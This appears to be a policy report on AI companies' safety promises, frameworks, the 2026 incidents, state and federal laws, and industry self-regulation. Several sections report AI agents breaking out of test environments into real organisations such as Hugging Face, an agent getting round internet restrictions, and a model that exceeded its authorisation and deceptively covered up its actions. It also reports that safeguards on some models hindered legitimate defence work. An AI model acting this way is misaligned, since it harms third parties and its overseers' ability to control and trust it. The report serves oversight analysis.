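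Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the promise to protect weights because they score one company, Palantir, inconsistently. With either score for Palantir, at least 10 of the 16 companies got no points for this promise.

Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of danger listed in the commitments, and only those two showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. Responsible Care similarly seems to have reduced chemical accidents but not pollution.

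### What can public evidence show?

A company lost a point whenever the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept a promise, so a lost point doesn't mean the company broke the promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, since the details could help a thief.

This makes low scores much harder to interpret than high ones. OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, so if those points are right, it kept between 25 and 30 parts of its promises. Apple scored 4, so it could have kept anywhere from 4 parts to all 30.

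Wang and colleagues also awarded some points generously. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against the commitment. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without defining what that meant. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although its encrypted messaging makes it harder to detect child abuse material.

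Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed a company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. Researchers can't easily correct for this kind of self-selection, because no law made AI companies publish figures comparable to the chemical plants' emissions data.

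Companies could provide better evidence without giving away secrets. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside what it says it has done to meet it. Wang and colleagues recommend that every company publish a report of this kind within six months of making a promise, and that future promises specify what would count as keeping them.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

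The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. Signers agreed to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risk below that level. They also agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy explaining which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

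It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that 8 of the 20 signers hadn't, including all three Chinese companies. Among the companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two of those eight, China's Z.ai and France's Mistral, still hadn't published one by June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, had never signed.

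The frameworks that do exist leave companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework got the highest score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have promised considerably more by adopting commitments that others had already made.

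Low scores are partly to be expected, because a young industry is being judged by the standards of much older ones. Vague wording is the more serious problem. In many frameworks, the company says that it "may consider" pausing, or will act "as appropriate". All 12 frameworks scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept.

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model whose hacking ability is "unacceptable". In tests, a new model breaks into 5 out of 100 simulated hospital networks. The company can decide that this is acceptable, and nobody can show that it has broken its promise. If it had promised to hold back any model that broke into more than 1 in 100, outsiders with the test results would know that it had to hold this one back.

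Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, so the scores don't measure what the companies did. A company might ignore a detailed framework, or be very careful in practice despite having a vague one.

The Future of Life Institute also tried to assess what companies do in practice. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it couldn't independently verify what companies told it.

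The grades also reflect the graders' views. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, whose customers can add their own safeguards and whose models anyone can examine. This is a reasonable objection to the overall grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

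### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require the company to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The title of Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), gives the company's reason for the change.

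The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, the others won't. Customers and researchers may then move to less careful companies, and the careful one will have less influence on how the technology develops.

Suppose three developers are equally advanced, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 6 per cent. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, so a pause by one company helps. But if the other two speed up in response, and the risk from each rises to 3 per cent, the total returns to about 6 per cent. The case for Anthropic's change therefore depends on how its competitors would react, which nobody has measured.

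Critics reply that a promise that depends on competitors may never apply. If three companies each promise to pause unless a close rival keeps going, all three can keep going indefinitely without breaking their promises. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers want each company to treat its pledge as a firm limit, whatever its competitors do.

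Conditional promises worked in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, but only because anyone who broke them was penalized. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would support a pause if all leading companies, including Chinese ones, joined on terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to pause before the others, and no such agreement exists.

Anthropic changed its pledge publicly rather than breaking it in secret, and any company that writes its own policy can do the same. The revised framework also commits Anthropic to outside reviews of its risk reports, and the institute's reviewers still judged it the most detailed in the industry. But the old pledge would have mattered most when a competitor was close behind and pausing was expensive, and Anthropic has now excluded that situation. The original promise clearly failed to last, even if the company's reasons for changing it were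 sincere.

### What went wrong in the summer of 2026

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself. Companies test their agents' hacking skills in closed environments meant to keep the agents away from real targets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in one of these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

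On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar failures. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Sanger, the companies discovered virtually all of the summer's incidents only after they had happened. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the attack, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

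The companies did not clearly break a specific promise. In 2023 they agreed to test their models for hacking ability, and OpenAI was running such a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The promise didn't specify how securely a company had to run the test.

The incidents also happened before the public could use the models involved in the tests, while much of the companies' safety work focuses on release. Before the attack, the institute's reviewers had warned that companies were paying too little attention to the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI told the institute that external testing of one model had finished only after a period of "broad internal use".

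The public knows a lot about these failures because the companies chose to publish reports and, in OpenAI's case, to let METR investigate. They deserve some credit for that. But a few months earlier, OpenAI had told the institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body about serious incidents. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company that failed to notice, the public might have found out only if OpenAI chose to disclose it.

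### When companies did stop

Both companies then slowed some of their own work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking skills, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

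In September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Later that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Sanger adds that it had shown high levels of deception, including covering up its actions.

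These decisions are good evidence that AI companies will sometimes give up money for safety. In July the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", in comments published by the Future of Life Institute. Two months later OpenAI held back a finished model because of its own safety tests. The Seoul commitments would also require this if OpenAI couldn't reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

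It is less clear that the companies stopped because of their promises. Anthropic paused some training six months after removing its pledge, so a company can restrain itself without one. Both companies also had strong reasons of their own to act. The break-ins had embarrassed them, and few customers would want an agent that might hack someone else's computers. OpenAI was facing a class-action lawsuit over Hugging Face. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

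The harder test would come if a company found a danger that the public couldn't see and that hadn't yet hurt anyone, while a competitor was about to release a better model. We can't tell from the companies' behaviour in 2026 what they would do then. Outsiders also don't know how often a company has found a worrying test result and released the model anyway.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

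Companies signed the White House accord in the middle of these pauses. Each of the six agreed to four things:

- controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
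- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the results and make sure that the company acts on them.

Sanger describes the accord as a close echo of the 2023 commitments. But its promises concern who checks the company's work, which the earlier ones largely left out, and its wording about hacking directly addresses what went wrong that summer. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord assigns no federal agency to supervise it and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. The signers accepted that, as the technology develops, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

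On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reports the White House's summary:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they will introduce the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

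The dates are an improvement on 2023, when companies made promises without saying when or how anyone could check them. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by January 1 will have missed a deadline it publicly accepted.

It will be much harder to tell whether the audits are any good. If a company's minimum standard is to review 1 per cent of its agents' actions, an auditor can truthfully report that the company met the standard even if the other 99 per cent included a break-in. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness, because the auditors didn't check emissions. The accord's published terms also don't require an AI company to release its auditor's findings.

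The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that some developers paid the outsiders who tested their models. Being paid by the developer could put auditors under the same kind of pressure as Boeing's delegates.

All five of the main American developers signed the accord, including xAI. It doesn't cover Chinese companies, Mistral, Microsoft or Amazon, although Microsoft and Amazon both signed the 2023 commitments.

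Some of the missing companies signed the French-led declaration of 9 November. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026; roughly, "Countries and tech giants unite! Three critical moves on AI") lists ten companies that signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI weren't on that list, but the declaration remains open to new signatures. Canada, France, Norway and several other countries also signed.

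Developers that joined agreed to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the text but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up.

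Some companies have acted without being forced, so "never" is too strong. The declaration could also make later promises easier to check. Its signers plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare different companies' models. But each company would still decide what was too sensitive to include, and could leave out the results that outsiders most need to see.

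## How are AI promises being turned into law, and who is shaping those laws?

An AI company's promises can have legal consequences in three ways. A consumer-protection agency can treat a broken promise as deception. A court deciding whether a company was careless can consider the precautions most AI companies take. A legislature can require companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California, New York and Illinois have done. These laws require roughly what the largest developers had already promised, so critics ask whether the companies are in effect writing their own rules.

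### When a broken promise is a deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces an American law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a commentary published four days after the first White House commitments, argues that this law covers those commitments. Companies don't have to make such promises, but the FTC can act if they break one they made to consumers. It has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own principles or voluntary programmes for protecting Europeans' data. The FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives an ordinary consumer, so vague wording only partly protects a company. State authorities have nearly identical powers.

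The same argument should apply to the White House accord. If a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks its controls but never hired one, it has made a false statement of fact that may have led some customers to choose the product. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the developer had hired an auditor who did a poor job, because the accord doesn't specify what auditors must test.

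Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises a thorough audit and delivers a mediocre one may end up in court, a risk it can avoid by saying nothing about audits. The 2023 commentary accepts that enforcing promises this way is no substitute for legislation.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called the accord "laughably toothless" in an interview (Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). She said laws on deception, hacking and defective products already apply to AI companies, but doubted that the current FTC would seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president.

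According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of several leading AI developers, and the firm's lawyers expect it to compel executives to testify. But the agency also set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta sees this as a sign that the FTC is moving away from cases that might burden innovation, though he adds that it still pursues companies that make deceptive claims about their AI products. A false claim about an audit would fit that description.

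### When industry practice defines carelessness

Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue the developer for negligence. The court then decides whether the developer took reasonable care, often by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* how this can give a voluntary commitment legal force. If companies promise a precaution, experts endorse it and most of the industry adopts it, a company that leaves it out may look careless.

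Suppose nine of ten developers run their hacking tests without internet access. The tenth doesn't, and its agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers can cite the other nine as evidence that the precaution was practical and that the industry thought it necessary. They can do this even if the tenth developer never signed a commitment, so negligence law can reach free riders, which deception law can't easily do.

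However, a negligence suit comes only after somebody has been hurt, and the victim has to prove what caused the harm. If all ten developers had run their tests on the open internet, the hospital would also have lost its best evidence. And as with nuclear accidents, a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the best-known lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, suing OpenAI on 29 September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that the suit relies on California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. Hugging Face isn't taking part. LASST claims it was harmed by having to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous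 hack of Hugging Face*. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The court may have to decide whether LASST's expenses entitle it to sue before considering how carefully OpenAI ran the test.

State officials can investigate without showing that they were harmed themselves. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face hack, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack*.

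### Laws that make companies write a plan and follow it

The most direct way to turn these promises into law is to pass a statute. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state, European and voluntary texts. It found in all of them that developers should write a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with secrets removed), assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. These four duties are promises in the Seoul commitments, but they are now legally required in California, New York and Illinois.

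The laws differ more in whom they cover and who checks:

| Law | Which developers it covers | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Those whose models took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Optional under the Act; the code requires it, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Enacted in 2024 |
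| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and annual revenue of at least $500 million | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
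| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, with separate duties for their evaluators | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Enacted in 2026 |

The European rules cover more models than the American laws because their threshold is lower. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models, all from xAI or OpenAI, had passed the American threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, and that about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so the American laws may also cover companies other than xAI and OpenAI. The European rules also apply to more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

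The EU combines a law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it gives little detail on how to do so. The code of practice provides that detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. This arrangement resembles the American rule on nuclear training, under which the industry supplied most of the method and the regulator could enforce the result.

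A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for 14 days, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first tests a model for seven days, it has broken its framework and possibly the law. The second can test for one day and argue that this was appropriate. The first company is then in more legal trouble, even though it tested for longer. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined used vague wording of this kind.

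These statutes still improve on purely voluntary frameworks because a developer covered by one breaks the law if it has no framework, or if it shows customers a framework that it ignores internally. Several companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments effectively declined to have a framework at all.

### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also explicitly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Required reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

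The exclusion makes sense for what happens inside a test. Developers test models by provoking dangerous behaviour, and a law that treated every alarming result as an incident might discourage them from looking for it. But once the agents had entered another company's computers, the incident had a real victim. A narrower exclusion could have covered the test without covering the break-in.

The EU's code lists a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate type of incident, with a five-day reporting deadline. Under a rule like that, a company must tell the authorities about a breach even if no one has been injured.

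State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished. In September he joined the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, the country's other main frontier AI laws, in asking developers to agree voluntarily to limits on how fast they advance AI, with outsiders checking that they comply. The sponsors sought this agreement because they thought the technology was likely to move faster than government could, but they did not regard it as a replacement for state or federal action (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

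### Would a federal law be a floor or a ceiling?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released the leading federal proposal as a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 and later divided it into eleven bills. The FRONTIER Act, the bill on frontier safety, went to the House on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Like the state laws, the Act would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and it would also require independent reviews. Under the June draft, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have inspected large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests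 some companies' models by agreement, would have overseen the auditing.

The draft set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that left one violation uncorrected for 30 days could owe $30 million. That is 6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but only 0.06 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. Under the Act's other main power, which doesn't depend on a company's size, the commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend work on a model, or stop using it internally, if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Such an order could matter far more than a fine, as a grounding or a production cap did for Boeing.

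In exchange, the June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. This is preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same matter. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Preemption can set a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a state requires developers to report an incident within 15 days, and Congress passes a law that allows 30. If the federal law is a ceiling, developers get 30 days in every state. If it is a floor, the state can keep its 15-day rule, and a company that operates nationally will probably report within 15 days everywhere to avoid running two systems. Supporters of state laws like a floor because it lets the strictest large state raise the standard for the rest of the country, and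 many companies dislike it for the same reason.

By November Trahan was rewriting the Act along these lines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports and add audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

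Her party will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Duball reported after the accord was signed that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A narrower bill that both parties support is therefore more likely than a strict one, and preemption is one of the few things Democrats can offer in return for Republican votes.

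Opponents of state laws have a reasonable case. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A company might spend money on fifty slightly different reports that make nobody safer. So far, though, only three states have passed frontier safety laws, and those laws share most of their contents. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that states had been a backstop while Congress stalled. CSIS similarly sees the states as testing different approaches that Congress can learn from.

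The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered officials to challenge some of them in court and to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that alter their models' outputs to comply with state law might be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. If a state required developers to correct a model that ranks women's job applications too low, a developer that quietly adjusted the rankings would satisfy the state but might face a federal case. The policy threatens laws like SB 53 less, since they mostly require companies to disclose and report information. But it shows that the same federal law that could enforce AI companies' promises could also be used against state rules.

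### Have AI companies captured the lawmakers?

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary on the White House accord, accuses the companies that signed it of writing the rules in advance. The accord mentions that its steps might one day become law. AI Central argues that the signers already have the safety teams and board committees the accord calls for, while smaller competitors would have to build them. Ferguson has also warned that companies could use safety rules as a "moat" against rivals.

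This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, but the laws passed so far don't fit it well. California and New York exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million, so a start-up with $20 million in revenue pays nothing to comply. The June federal draft had a similar limit. The theory would fit better if companies campaigned to remove these exemptions, or if a law required every developer to copy the accord's four layers of control.

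Ferguson has also questioned why AI companies ask for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law so that they can agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Rivals that agree to hold back a product can harm their customers, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would need the same exemption, so the request doesn't reveal its motives. Ferguson also serves an administration that opposes new regulation, which gives him a reason to doubt companies that ask for it.

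The evidence is better for corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens rules that would restrain it. California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after strong industry opposition. Lawmakers in New York and California later wrote compulsory outside evaluations into the RAISE Act and SB 53, then removed them. CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to the requirement in New York and attributes the difficulty of enacting it in both states partly to the industry. It concludes that the strictest bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

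The removal of outside evaluations comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard:

- **The public interest.** A group of experts that Newsom himself commissioned recommended third-party evaluations in 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". A fair objection is that few people are qualified to do these evaluations, and the EU's code excuses a developer that can't find any.
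- **The move away from it.** The requirement was in both bills at some stage and isn't in either law.
- **The industry's part.** Companies opposed the requirement, and lawmakers removed it afterwards. But legislators also had to satisfy a governor who had already vetoed one bill, and he may have had his own doubts.

The first two parts are fairly convincing, and the third is plausible but unproven. Illinois lawmakers faced the same industry and kept the requirement, so the companies have a lot of influence over these laws but don't control them. Even the weaker laws in California and New York give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have, so any capture here is the weak kind.

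There is less evidence of regulatory capture in the exclusion that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported. KQED reports that legislators softened SB 53 to overcome the industry's objections, but that doesn't show that any company asked for this exclusion.

It is harder to judge whether preemption counts as capture, because it hasn't happened. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and the campaign group Public Citizen objected to its preemption of state laws. If Congress cancelled Illinois's audits and put nothing as strong in their place, the case for capture would be much stronger. The June draft would have replaced those audits with audits every six months, so it can't fairly be called a plan to abolish oversight. Legislators in two states have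 already dropped audits, and the danger is that negotiators will do the same to the draft while keeping its preemption.

### Who else understands the technology?

The companies' defenders can reply that lawmakers consult the companies because nobody else knows enough. Only a few companies can build these models, and their engineers are often the first to learn what the models can do. Even Bores and colleagues, who want stricter laws, say the developers "have the technical expertise". A legislator who ignored the developers might require a test that doesn't work, or set a threshold that misses the most dangerous models.

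As with Boeing's engineers, this is a good reason to use what the companies know, but not to let them decide whether outsiders may check their work. Lawmakers can also ask other experts. Bengio and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead work on the EU's code, and Bommasani was an author of the report that Newsom commissioned. CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years. An office with that budget could hire people able to tell legislators whether a company's objection to a rule is technical or commercial.

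## Do the conditions that made self-regulation work hold for AI?

While Congress debates a federal AI law, several people in and around the industry want the companies to police one another, as nuclear operators have done through INPO since 1979. Frontier AI, like the nuclear industry, has only a few leading companies. But those companies compete fiercely for customers, there is no agreed way to measure how safe their models are, and no federal agency can shut them down as the NRC can shut down a reactor. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably be much weaker than the original.

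### Few companies, but no licence to keep others out

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a self-regulatory body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members. That is few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, as the nuclear executives did. The major American developers except xAI already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on managing risks.

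INPO could sign up every operator because nobody can run a reactor without a federal licence, but anyone with enough money and chips can train an AI model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An American industry body can't enforce its rules on a company that never joined it.

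Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download a copy. A nuclear plant can fix a problem after INPO gives it a bad grade, but a developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies. An inspection by outsiders could therefore prevent harm only if it took place before the model's release.

A law could apply to some foreign developers. If Congress required models to pass a safety test before being sold in the United States, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to pass it too. Kahn points out that this would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

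### Would one company's accident hurt the others?

American support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, cites these figures in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* and argues that an accident at one AI company could now harm the others too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly urges every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

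But customers who stop trusting one AI company can go to another. For example, an accident might cost a developer customers worth $10 billion a year. If a quarter of that business leaves AI altogether and the rest is split equally between two competitors, each competitor gains $3.75 billion. The competitors lose from the accident only if something else outweighs this gain, such as new government restrictions that cost each of them $5 billion.

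The damage has not yet spread far. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic kept preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. David Victor, the INPO adviser who wants a similar body for AI, doubts in the Los Angeles Times that any incident so far is serious enough to lead to one. A disaster that killed people might change this, as Bhopal did for the chemical industry.

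### Rivals with secrets to keep

The comparison with INPO's early years is weakest on competition. Most nuclear operators were utilities with regulated prices, so they lost little by being careful or by showing one another how they worked. Thomas explains that AI developers who spend longer on safety release their models later and may lose customers, and then the investors who pay for their next model.

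Safeguards can also drive away customers by hindering legitimate work. According to a *Fortune* report linked in Kahn's newsletter, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight off the July attack because the safeguards on American models hindered its defence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that competition can also improve safety. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, since developers compete for a small number of researchers. But he gives no figures, and rivals are probably quicker to copy an easy practice than one that would delay a release.

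Competition also makes inspection harder. INPO borrows engineers from other utilities, but Victor expects few AI companies would lend out key employees or risk exposing trade secrets. He would instead hire some of the many engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay.

AI companies have tried a limited form of peer review. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. INPO's inspectors go further, examining a nuclear plant's equipment, training and management. The worst AI failures of 2026 happened during companies' internal tests, so a check that covered only released models would have missed them.

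### What would an inspector measure?

INPO can count how often a reactor shuts down automatically, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no "settled science" for assessing frontier models. Models eventually score so highly on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about aircraft safety standards.

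AI also changes quickly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes a November 2026 report by METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though METR's researchers were uncertain and partly disagreed. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who finds the same reactor after a year, an AI inspector may find a model that can do things last year's tests didn't cover.

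Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and monitor it continuously rather than rely on one test of one model. This makes sense for a product that keeps changing. But the auditors of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, also concentrated on processes, and researchers found no benefit. An AI body would need to measure results as well. For example, it could count how often agents get out of their test environments, much as researchers count unplanned reactor shutdowns. But a low count might only mean that a company was bad at noticing these escapes, since the companies discovered most of the 2026 incidents after the event.

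### Who could make a company listen?

A nuclear company that ignores INPO may face higher insurance bills, angry directors and eventually action by the NRC. The Frontier Model Forum has no legal authority over its members.

Insurers might charge a careless AI developer more, but they can't cover the worst outcomes. Thomas reports that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A $500 million policy would cover only 0.25 per cent of a $200 billion loss, so its price would barely reflect the danger to everyone else. Insurers have had some success in computer security, mainly by making customers adopt well-known basic precautions.

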